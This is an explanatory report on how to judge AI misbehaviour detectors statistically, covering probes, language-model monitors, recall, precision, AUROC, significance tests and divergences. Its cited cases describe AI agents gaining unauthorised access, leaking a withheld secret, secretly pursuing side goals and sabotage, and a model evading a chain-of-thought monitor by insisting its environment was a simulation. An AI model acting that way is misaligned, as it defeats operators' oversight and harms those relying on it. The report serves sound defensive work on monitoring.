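# What statistical evidence should justify deploying an AI misbehaviour detector

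## What does a misbehaviour detector do, and how are its errors counted?

A misbehaviour detector scores an AI system's actions, writing or internal computations for signs of dangerous behaviour, such as deception, sabotage or cheating, and raises an alarm when the score is high enough. Developers need detectors most for AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by calling tools such as a command line, a mail client or a payment service. These agents can delete files, send money or break into other computers, and they produce far more text than staff could read.

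Serious cases are rare. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work for signs of internet access. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents.

A detector can err by missing misbehaviour or by flagging innocent work. Researchers report these errors in many forms, and some are much better guides than others to whether the detector would be useful.

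### Three kinds of detector

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights to examples labelled as misbehaving or innocent. Since the model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that does the same job about as well. The paper's probes detect users' requests for help with cyberattacks, which are misuse by a person rather than misbehaviour by the model, but the same statistics apply.

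A probe needs access to the model's internals, and it can learn to track something other than the misbehaviour it is meant to detect. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for probes partly on the ground that a linear probe has no goals and so cannot collude with the model it monitors. It also acknowledges that probes may generalise worse to unfamiliar cases than language models do.

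The second kind of detector is a language model that receives a transcript and an instruction and returns a verdict or a number. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues had language models give each step of an agent's work a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Some detectors of this kind see only the agent's actions. Others also read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this as potentially far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone. A language model needs no labelled examples to start and applies broad knowledge to unfamiliar cases. However, Kramár and colleagues note that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running the system. The detector can also be misled by false statements in a transcript. When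 Anthropic ran its newer chain-of-thought detectors over the incidents described above, they missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model repeatedly stated in its reasoning that its environment was a simulation.

The third kind of detector is a classifier trained on records of tool calls. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, study these classifiers as a defence against hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or e-mail that the agent will read. A hijacked agent has to act through its tools, so a detector can look for signs of hijacking in the log of its calls. Their simplest detectors measure how often the agent called each tool, how long the session ran and what share of the calls wrote something. Other classifiers use the content of each call. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a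 small one, with 66 million parameters, trained on 11,671 tool calls, most of them shell commands. A larger model had labelled each call safe, warning or critical, so the classifier learned to reproduce that model's judgements, including its mistakes.

Comparisons between kinds of detector are easy to misread, because the detectors usually differ in more than their inputs. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tested several on the same cases. An agent holds a secret, such as an access token, that its operator has told it never to share, and a second agent asks for it over as many as 20 rounds. The first agent often refuses several times and then gives in. The detector must pick out the call (one request to the model, ending in a reply or a tool call) that leaks the secret, before the model has written any of that output. On fresh test runs with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B,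 a probe, which reads the model's activations, caught 31 of 38 leaking calls. Jev, a commercial language model with no training on the task, caught 10 of 38 at a similar rate of false alarms. However, a crude text classifier that only weighs which words occur came close to the probe after training on the same labelled calls. Raghav concludes that most of the probe's lead over Jev came from the labels rather than the activations.

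### From case to alarm

Whatever it reads, a detector gives each case a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Raghav set the probe's threshold so that 5% of calls would score above it in runs where nobody had asked for the secret. A calibration set is a group of innocent cases that developers keep apart from training and testing and use to choose the threshold.

Some detectors give the operator few thresholds to choose from. A language model that answers only yes or no has no adjustable threshold, and one that gives whole-number scores from 0 to 100 has only about a hundred settings. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that this can limit how strict the operator can be. If 2% of innocent cases receive the maximum score, every threshold that raises any alarms will flag at least 2% of innocent cases.

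A detector's error rate also depends on the alarm unit, which is whatever one alarm counts against: a message, an action, a session or a whole task. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes what an operator deploys as a score, a threshold and an aggregation rule, which turns many scores into one decision. A session may contain hundreds of scored steps, and a common rule is to take the highest score. In Raghav's experiment, the probe flagged 5.5% of the calls in runs where the agent never gave in, but 59% of those runs contained at least one flagged call. Both figures describe the same detector at the same threshold, so a reader who sees only the first will badly underestimate how many runs the detector would disturb.

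What happens next depends on the use the operator makes of the alarm.

A detector can block the action it flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment. When it fires, it stops the tool call from running, ends the task and alerts a human. A mistaken block stops legitimate work, so operators of blocking detectors tend to set thresholds that produce few false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which studies classifiers that block harmful conversations, compares systems at a threshold where they refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

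An alarm can instead send the case to a reviewer. Abbasi and colleagues assume this arrangement, in which the detector scores each session once, after it has finished, and an alarm sends the session to an analyst. The damage may be done by then, so a true alarm finds a hijacking but does not prevent it. OpenAI's procedure falls between blocking and review. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company halts a flagged process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under review, some alarms may never reach a person. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* observes that Anthropic publishes how often its detectors flag artificial attack transcripts, but that later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone sees it.

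The least intrusive way to use a detector is to only log its alarms. The guard in *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), built for agents that spend money, has separate modes for observing and enforcing. The observing mode lets a developer do a shadow run, in which the detector scores live traffic but its alarms trigger no action. A log also helps developers find suspicious exchanges later. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a single setting had disabled both the blocking and the logging of Anthropic's classifiers on those chats, so nobody could later find the suspicious exchanges without going back to the raw transcripts.

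### The four outcomes

A case either contains misbehaviour or doesn't, and the detector either flags it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows how many cases had each outcome in Raghav's test of the probe on Qwen3-32B. The number of false alarms is approximate because it is calculated from the published figure that 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks.

| | Leaking calls | Innocent calls | All calls |
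|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 31 (true alarms) | about 98 (false alarms) | about 129 |
| No alarm | 7 (misses) | about 1,689 (correct silence) | about 1,696 |
| Total | 38 | 1,787 | 1,825 |

Four rates come out of this table.

- Recall is the share of misbehaving cases that raise an alarm: 31/38, or 82%. Other names for it are true positive rate, sensitivity and detection rate.
- The false alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that raise an alarm: 98/1,787, or 5.5%. Many papers call it the false positive rate, or FPR.
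- Precision is the share of alarms that are true: 31/129, or 24%.
- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all cases that contain misbehaviour: 38/1,825, or 2.1%.

Some papers, such as *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), report the miss rate, which is one minus recall. Here it would be 7/38, or 18%.

The false alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse because both involve false alarms. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent calls that raise an alarm, while precision is the share of alarms that are correct. In this table, the 98 false alarms make up 5.5% of the many innocent calls but 76% of the 129 alarms.

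Recall and the false alarm rate each use a single column of the table, so both would have stayed the same if the test had contained ten times as many innocent calls of the same sort. Precision uses both columns and would have fallen, as Bayes' rule implies. A precision figure therefore applies only to a particular mix of misbehaving and innocent cases. Yang and colleagues pair every misbehaving example with an innocent one, which fixes prevalence at 50%, so any precision computed on their benchmark would hold only where half of all cases are bad.

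### All thresholds at once

A detector's operating point is its recall and false alarm rate at the threshold in use. Lowering the threshold can raise either or both, but cannot reduce either. To see the whole trade-off, suppose a detector gives four misbehaving cases scores of 95, 80, 60 and 30, and five innocent cases scores of 70, 40, 20, 10 and 5.

| Alarm if score is above | True alarms | False alarms | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
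|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2 | 0 | 2/4 = 50% | 0/5 = 0% | 2/2 = 100% |
| 65 | 2 | 1 | 2/4 = 50% | 1/5 = 20% | 2/3 = 67% |
| 50 | 3 | 1 | 3/4 = 75% | 1/5 = 20% | 3/4 = 75% |
| 35 | 3 | 2 | 3/4 = 75% | 2/5 = 40% | 3/5 = 60% |
| 25 | 4 | 2 | 4/4 = 100% | 2/5 = 40% | 4/6 = 67% |
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 4/4 = 100% | 5/5 = 100% | 4/9 = 44% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with a point for every threshold. Here its height is 50% until the false alarm rate reaches 20%, then 75% until it reaches 40%, and 100% from there on. The area under the curve (AUROC) is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.85.

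The same number comes out of a count of pairs. Four misbehaving and five innocent cases form 20 pairs, and the misbehaving case has the higher score in 17 of them: 17/20 = 0.85. This holds in general. AUROC is the chance that a random misbehaving case outscores a random innocent one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of a random misbehaving case and S⁻ that of a random innocent one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

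Published results cover most of that range. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors spent 90 minutes on a record of AI research work and then estimated the probability of sabotage. Their AUROC was 0.59. With an alarm threshold of 54%, recall was 51% and the false alarm rate was 31%. Lowering the threshold to 30% raised recall to 82% and the false alarm rate to 73%. Near the top of the range, Hollinsworth and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.987 for their best probe on SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which some agents secretly pursue a second goal. The strongest language model that read only the agents' actions scored 0.977.

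A detector with a high AUROC can still score some innocent cases above malicious ones. In *SilentCall*'s data, the highest-scoring innocent tool call, at 0.9975, outscored every malicious one, so any threshold low enough to catch an attack would also raise at least one false alarm. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many such calls occur each week and who has to deal with them, neither of which is reflected in AUROC.

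### A million sessions a week

This report uses an invented deployment as its common test. A company runs one million agent sessions a week. Of these, 100 contain the misbehaviour the detector is meant to find, so prevalence is 0.01%, or one session in 10,000. The alarm unit is the session. Each alarm goes to a reviewer, and the reviewers can check a total of 1,000 alarms a week.

The limit on staff time is the realistic part of the example. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that operators set their threshold according to how much their reviewers can handle, and cites a 2024 protocol by Greenblatt and colleagues that allowed human review of 2% of an agent's runs. The staff in the example can review 0.1%. The following sections cover how to judge whether a given detector is usable under these conditions.

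Published evaluations seldom settle that directly. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven of them, all of detectors for compromised or anomalous agents. In the test sets that mixed both classes, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the cases. None of the eleven varied that share, and only four gave any measure that covers all thresholds. The evidence that researchers offer for detectors in general falls into five kinds, and each answers a different question:

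- Significance tests: could chance alone easily have produced the difference between the scores of misbehaving and innocent cases?
- Effect sizes: how large is the difference between the two average scores, compared with the spread within each group?
- Divergences: how far apart are the two distributions as a whole?
- ROC measures: how much misbehaviour does the detector catch at a given false alarm rate, or on average over all of them?
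- Measures that depend on prevalence: of the alarms raised in a particular deployment, how many are true?

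## Does a statistically significant difference show that a detector works?

No. A significant difference is evidence that a detector's scores are related to misbehaviour, but the relationship can be far too weak to be useful.

Suppose researchers run a detector on a set of misbehaving sessions and a set of innocent ones, and the misbehaving sessions get the higher average score. Even a worthless detector would produce some difference, because two samples almost never have exactly the same average. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large under the null hypothesis, which is the assumption that the scores have no connection with misbehaviour. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

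Patra and Jha (2026) explain in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of ten years of debate over statistical methods, that the p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.01 therefore doesn't mean the detector has a 99% chance of working. The p-value also doesn't measure how large or important a difference is.

### How sample size produces significance

To test a difference between two averages, researchers divide it by its standard error, which is the typical amount by which chance would move the difference from one sample to the next. The result is a number called z, and a larger z means a smaller p-value. If both groups have n cases and the same spread of scores, then

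z = d × √(n/2)

where d, the effect size, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within each group. The effect size depends on the detector and the cases. The researchers choose n.

The table shows the result for a very weak detector (d = 0.1) as the test gets larger. It assumes that the scores in each group have a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that the measured difference equals the true one.

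| Cases per group | z | p-value | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 1.3% |
| 500 | 1.6 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 1.3% |
| 5,000 | 5.0 | 0.0000006 | 0.53 | 1.3% |
| 50,000 | 15.8 | below 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0.53 | 1.3% |

With 5,000 cases per group, the p-value is below one in a million, but the detector flags only 1.3% of misbehaving cases when it flags 1% of innocent ones. In the deployment with a million sessions a week, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would use up the reviewers' 1,000 weekly checks, and the detector would find a misbehaving session about once every seven weeks. If reviewers checked 1,000 random sessions a week instead, they would find one about every ten weeks.

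Small tests can mislead in the other direction, by making a good detector's result look weak. A detector with d = 2 is far better than the nearly useless one in the table, but with ten cases per group its z would be only about 4.5, so it would have the larger p-value.

A well-documented example of this mistake comes from research on human lie detection. In 2014, ten Brinke and colleagues concluded that people detect liars better unconsciously than consciously. Participants watched interrogations and were then little better than chance at saying who was lying. In a second task, they sorted words such as "honest" and "deceitful" after a picture of a suspect flashed up too briefly to notice. They were 4.4 milliseconds faster on average when the word correctly described the suspect (p = 0.03).

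*Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy* (Franz and von Luxburg, 2014) reanalysed the data. Its two classifiers used each reaction time to predict whether the word and the picture had matched, and they were right 50.6% and 49.3% of the time. Reaction times had a standard deviation of 146.5 milliseconds from trial to trial, so a shift of 4.4 milliseconds was too small to detect in any single trial. The significance test had compared averages over thousands of trials, which brought the standard error of the comparison down to only 2 milliseconds. More trials would have reduced that error further without making any single trial easier to classify.

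Significance tests can also lead researchers to include signals in a predictor that barely improve it. In simulations from *An Entropy-based Coefficient of Determination with Adjustment of Optimization Bias* (2026), significance tests selected a group of weak signals 87% to 98% of the time, although these signals added very little to the predictions.

### From effect size to recall

The usual remedy is to report the effect size, d, alongside the p-value, because d doesn't grow with the sample size. By a common convention from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, d also determines the whole ROC curve.

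To see why, we can rescale the scores so that innocent cases have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Misbehaving cases then have a mean of d and the same standard deviation. We write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

Take the score of a random misbehaving case minus that of a random innocent one. This difference has a mean of d and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. AUROC is the chance that it is above zero:

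AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

which matches the derivation in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*.

For recall, start with the threshold t. The share of innocent cases above it is Φ(−t), so a chosen false alarm rate (FPR) requires t = −Φ⁻¹(FPR). For a rate of 1%, t is 2.33. The share of misbehaving cases above the same threshold is Φ(d − t), which gives

Recall = Φ(d + Φ⁻¹(FPR))

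| Effect size d | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false alarm rate | Recall at a 0.1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 6% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 46% |

A conventionally "large" effect of 0.8 therefore catches about 6% of misbehaviour at a 1% false alarm rate. Because the invented company has 100 misbehaving sessions a week, the last column also gives the number it would catch each week. To catch 80 of them at a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, it would need a d of about 3.9. Cohen's labels were meant for describing differences between groups in behavioural research, which doesn't require picking out individuals at such a low false alarm rate.

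Medical screening has the same problem. A polygenic risk score adds up the effects of many genetic variants to predict who will get a disease, and researchers choose the variants by statistical significance. *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores* (Hingorani, 2025) found that a typical score separates future patients from everyone else by only 0.4 standard deviations, so it detects 11% of future patients at a 5% false alarm rate. Detecting 80% would require a separation of 2.5 standard deviations. One research group used data from more than a million people to improve its heart disease score and called the improvement "significant", but the detection rate rose only from 11% to 14%.

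An effect size is only relevant if researchers compute it on the unit that alarms will be about. The lie detection study's d of 0.27 described differences between averages, with one value per participant. On single trials, d was 0.03. A detector study can inflate d in the same way by averaging scores over many steps when alarms will be about single steps. If the noise in each step is independent, averaging over 100 steps multiplies d by ten.

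### When the formulas fail

Real scores often don't have two bell curves of equal width. If the spreads differ, researchers can still define d by dividing by a pooled standard deviation (the square root of the average of the two variances), and the AUROC formula then still holds. The recall formula does not. These three detectors all have d = 2:

| Spread of scores | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false alarm rate | Recall at a 0.1% false alarm rate |
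|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as wide for misbehaving cases | 0.92 | 66% | 51% |
| Equal | 0.92 | 37% | 14% |
| Twice as wide for innocent cases | 0.92 | 7% | 0.1% |

*Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* recommends AUROC for comparing observers because it takes unequal spreads into account. AUROC does this by averaging the hit rate over all false alarm rates, so it is little help to an operator who can tolerate only the lowest ones.

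Heavy tails, meaning more extreme scores than a bell curve would produce, can greatly reduce recall even when they involve very few cases. Take the detector with d = 3, and suppose that 0.5% of innocent cases are hard negatives, which look like misbehaviour and have the same distribution of scores as misbehaving cases. The effect size falls only from 3 to 2.95, and AUROC stays at 0.98. But to keep the false alarm rate at 0.1%, the operator has to raise the threshold above most of the hard negatives, and recall drops from 46% to 19%. So d is reasonable for a rough guess at recall, but researchers who have the scores should count the alarms directly.

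### What significance tests are good for

A significance test can stop researchers from mistaking a chance result for evidence that a detector works. Suppose a detector flags four of five cases of misbehaviour and one of five cases without it. Flagging five of the ten cases at random would do at least as well about one time in ten.

Luck becomes a bigger problem when researchers try many versions of a detector. If they fit a probe to each of 40 layers of a model and none of the probes works, they should expect about two to be significant at the 0.05 level. A standard correction, Holm's procedure, compares the smallest of the 40 p-values with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Chandrahas (2026) applied it in *evalci* to a published ranking of nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons,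 three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, and results for each question could have revealed more real differences.

Checking results repeatedly also makes a false positive more likely. In a simulation by Patra and Jha, researchers checked their data up to 100 times and stopped as soon as p fell below 0.05. In 37.6% of studies, they found an effect that didn't exist. A developer who keeps adding test cases until a detector's result becomes significant runs the same risk.

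Tests are also useful for choosing between two detectors, provided that both score the same cases. Suppose two detectors have the same false alarm rate, and detector A catches 60 of 100 misbehaving cases while detector B catches 50. If each had scored a different set of 100 cases, the p-value would be about 0.15. Now suppose they scored the same 100 cases, of which both caught 48, A alone caught 12 and B alone caught 2. McNemar's test uses only the 14 cases where they disagree. If the detectors were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain in precision from such pairing "free", because it requires no extra data. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates that, without pairing, two models scoring near 50% on a test of 164 programming problems would have to differ by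 11 percentage points to reach p = 0.05.

All of these tests assume that the cases are independent. Ten steps from one session, or ten rewordings of one question, contain less information than ten unrelated cases. Chandrahas cites Miller's finding that standard errors can more than triple after accounting for this grouping.

Even a careful, paired comparison can find a difference that matters little. In a study of detectors for hijacked agents, Abbasi and colleagues compared AlignmentCheck, a released detector that has a language model judge each action, with a simple classifier trained on tool counts and other features of a session. On AgentDrift, a set of synthetic sessions, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.879 and AlignmentCheck, running on an open-weight model, had 0.856. The 95% interval for the gap of 0.023 ran from 0.002 to 0.043, which excludes zero, so the difference is statistically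 significant at the 5% level.

An operator would have little reason to care about this difference. With thresholds set in the same way, each detector caught 77% of the attacks. The classifier flagged 19% of innocent sessions and AlignmentCheck 17%, so AlignmentCheck did slightly better at this operating point despite its lower AUROC. Both false alarm rates were far too high for the invented company. On a second benchmark, AgentDojo, which consists of recorded agent runs, AlignmentCheck had an AUROC of 0.930 and the classifier 0.473, which is no better than guessing. The interval from the first benchmark reflected only chance variation in which synthetic sessions were in the test, not how results might change on a different kind of session.

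### Evidence about a model rather than a session

A difference too small for flagging individual sessions can still be used to answer questions about many sessions together, such as whether a new version of a model misbehaves more often than the old one.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, considers how to interpret a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after further training. With 1,000 answers from each version, that is 4 misaligned answers against 9, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six. With 10,000 answers from each, it is 40 against 90, and chance would produce a gap that large about once in 100,000 times. These probabilities assume that the answers are independent and that whoever judges them makes no mistakes.

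Kaplan checks those assumptions by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. Most of the tests use six wordings of each question, and the analysis treats the question, not the wording, as the independent unit. The method reliably detects shifts of a few percentage points with a modest number of questions, so it would need many more questions to confirm a rise of half a point.

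In the main experiment, Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers showed no detectable change until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A developer could reasonably delay a release or test the model further because of that result, but it doesn't show which answers in live use are bad.

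Research on training data shows that evidence about a whole dataset can be much stronger than evidence about any single item in it. Someone who suspects that a company trained a model on their dataset can test whether the model saw one particular item or the dataset as a whole. *Dataset Inference* (2021) describes a setting in which the test on single items does only slightly better than chance, while the test on the whole dataset succeeds nearly every time. If each item separates the two possibilities by d = 0.1 and the noise is independent, the average of 900 items separates them by d = 0.1 × √900 = 3. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for test questions that leaked into a language model's training data, therefore presents its method as a test on sets and not as a classifier of single items.

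A misbehaviour detector usually can't average over many cases in this way. The 100 misbehaving sessions in the invented deployment are scattered among a million, and nobody knows in advance which ones to average. Averaging helps if the suspicious sessions are already grouped, for example by user account or model version, but the alarm then applies to the whole group.

### The dispute over significance thresholds

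*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) presents six principles from the American Statistical Association (ASA), two of which bear directly on detectors. First, a p-value does not measure the size of an effect or the importance of a result, and any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough. Second, business and policy decisions should not depend only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

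Patra and Jha describe a 2018 proposal by Benjamin and colleagues to lower the significance threshold for new discoveries to 0.005. Lakens and colleagues replied that researchers should justify their threshold case by case, based on the consequences of errors and the prior plausibility of the claim. Others wanted to abandon the yes-or-no verdict, and a 2019 editorial in the American Statistical Association's own journal advised researchers to stop using the phrase "statistically significant".

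The defenders replied through a task force that the ASA's president had appointed. In *The ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability*, Benjamini, De Veaux and colleagues (2021) wrote that significance tests "are important tools that should not be abandoned" and that thresholds help when people have to act. They added that a threshold should reflect the consequences of a wrong decision, and that significance does not necessarily measure practical importance. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) argues that giving up thresholds would mean giving up p-values, and that researchers should set a suitable threshold before each investigation. *Choosing alpha post hoc* (2024) points out that researchers who switch to confidence intervals still have to choose a level, such as 95%.

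An operator must decide whether to switch a detector on, so some threshold is unavoidable. But lowering the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 wouldn't help, because the detector with d = 0.1 passes either one once the test has enough samples.

A better fix is to change the null hypothesis. Patra and Jha describe methods in which researchers choose in advance the smallest effect worth caring about. For example, a company might decide that a detector is worth running only if its recall exceeds 50% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The null hypothesis is then that recall is 50% or less. If the detector catches 62 of 100 misbehaving test cases at the threshold set for that false alarm rate, the p-value is about 0.01, which this time is evidence of useful performance on cases like those in the test. The company would still need a separate, much larger set of innocent cases to establish the false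 alarm rate. The detector with d = 0.1 would fail this test, and adding more cases would not change that.

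## What do divergence measures say about how good a detector could be?

A divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Unlike an effect size, it depends on the whole of both distributions, so it can set a limit on how well any detector using the same data could perform. If the two distributions overlap heavily, no amount of training will enable a detector to separate them. However, a large divergence doesn't guarantee a useful detector.

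### Four measures on one example

Suppose an agent deletes a log file in 50% of misbehaving sessions and 10% of innocent ones, and a detector can observe only whether the file was deleted. Let P be the distribution of observations in misbehaving sessions and Q the distribution in innocent ones. The likelihood ratio of an observation x, P(x)/Q(x), is how many times as probable x is in a misbehaving session as in an innocent one. Here it is 5 for a deletion and 5/9 for no deletion.

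| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation (TV) | Largest P(A) − Q(A) over all events A | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.40 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖Q) | Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)) | 0.5 ln 5 + 0.5 ln(5/9) = 0.51 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q | ½ × 0.087 + ½ × 0.116 = 0.10 |
| Rényi divergence of order infinity | ln of the largest P(x)/Q(x) | ln 5 = 1.61 |

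Total variation runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Jensen–Shannon runs from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69. The other two have no upper limit. KL is the average log likelihood ratio of a misbehaving session. It depends on the order of the distributions, and KL(Q‖P) is only 0.37 here.

### What each measure limits

Recall is the chance of an alarm under P and the false alarm rate is the chance of an alarm under Q, so total variation is the largest possible value of recall minus false alarm rate. In the example, a detector that flags every deletion reaches that maximum, with 50% recall and a 10% false alarm rate.

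Since the limit holds at every threshold, the ROC curve can't rise above the line where recall equals the false alarm rate plus TV. The area under that line, once recall is capped at 100%, gives a limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derived this limit for detectors of machine-written text, but it holds for any two distributions. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a total variation of at least 0.55. A detector may fall well short of the limit. For example, the limit is 0.82 at a total variation of 0.4, but the deletion detector's AUROC is 0.70.

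KL limits detectors indirectly, through Pinsker's inequality:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

The inequality holds for either order of the distributions. In the example, KL(P‖Q) gives a limit of 0.51 and KL(Q‖P) gives 0.43, while the true total variation is 0.40. Once KL exceeds 2, the inequality is no help, because total variation can't exceed 1 anyway. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Generalised Pinsker Inequalities*, worked out the tightest possible versions for KL and several other divergences. By their formula, the Jensen–Shannon value of 0.10 limits total variation to 0.44. (They define total variation as twice the quantity used here, as do some other authors, so readers should check the definition before comparing figures.)

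The Rényi measure limits how much a reviewer can learn from an alarm. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is recall divided by the false alarm rate. This is an average of the likelihood ratios of the cases the detector flags, so it can't exceed the largest of them, which is 5 in the example. By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by its likelihood ratio. In the deployment with a million sessions a week, where one session in 10,000 involves misbehaviour, at most about one alarm in 2,000 would be true. For half the alarms to be true, the ratio would have to be about 10,000.

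These limits apply to anything a developer could compute from the same data. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that processing data never increases a divergence in the Rényi family, which includes KL. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence have the same property. To exceed a limit, the developer has to give the detector new data, such as the model's activations in addition to its actions.

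### The best possible detector

*On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) treats a test as a rule of behaviour that can't establish whether a hypothesis is true in a particular case, but can limit how often its user will be wrong in the long run. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the best rule is the likelihood-ratio test, which is the most powerful test at any given significance level (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Neyman-Pearson lemma*). A detector that raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold therefore has the highest recall possible at that false alarm rate.

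The reasoning resembles shopping on a fixed budget. Suppose sessions fall into four groups according to the most suspicious thing the agent did:

| Most suspicious act | Share of misbehaving sessions | Share of innocent sessions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned off logging | 20% | 0.1% | 200 |
| Edited a test | 30% | 1% | 30 |
| Retried a blocked command | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| None of these | 20% | 78.9% | 0.25 |

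An operator who can tolerate a false alarm rate of 0.1% should flag only the first group, which gives 20% recall. Flagging a tenth of the sessions with edited tests instead would produce just as many false alarms but only 3% recall. If the operator can tolerate a false alarm rate of 1.1%, flagging the second group as well raises recall to 50%.

Total variation can correspond to a threshold that no operator would choose. In this example it is 0.59, and to reach it the operator has to flag every group with a likelihood ratio above 1, which gives 80% recall at a false alarm rate of 21.1%. In the million-session deployment, that is about 211,000 alarms a week. At the strictest threshold, the reviewers would get about 1,020 alarms a week, just over what they can check, and 20 of those would be true.

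Developers never know P and Q exactly, but they can approximate the best ranking of cases with a classifier that estimates each case's probability of misbehaviour. At any fixed prevalence, the true probability rises with the likelihood ratio, so perfect estimates would produce the best ranking. If prevalence changed, the probabilities would change but the ranking would not.

The lemma also assumes that each hypothesis fully specifies a single distribution, which Neyman and Pearson called a simple hypothesis. But misbehaviour takes many forms, including sabotage and deception, and the likelihood ratio that best detects one form may detect another poorly.

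### Large divergence, poor detector

Suppose 1% of misbehaving sessions contain a mark that innocent sessions never show, and the sessions are otherwise identical. The mark has an infinite likelihood ratio, so KL(P‖Q) and the Rényi measure are both infinite. But the best detector without false alarms has a recall of 1%. In the million-session deployment, it would find one misbehaving session a week. To find more, the operator would have to flag unmarked sessions at random. Total variation is only 0.01 here, which reflects the detector's low recall much better.

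Total variation can also mislead, because it can be high even when most of a detector's alarms are false. If a detector has 80% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, the total variation between misbehaving and innocent cases must be at least 0.79, which is a high value. In the million-session deployment, that detector would raise 80 true alarms and 9,999 false ones each week. The reviewers could check only a tenth of them, so if they picked alarms at random they would find about eight misbehaving sessions.

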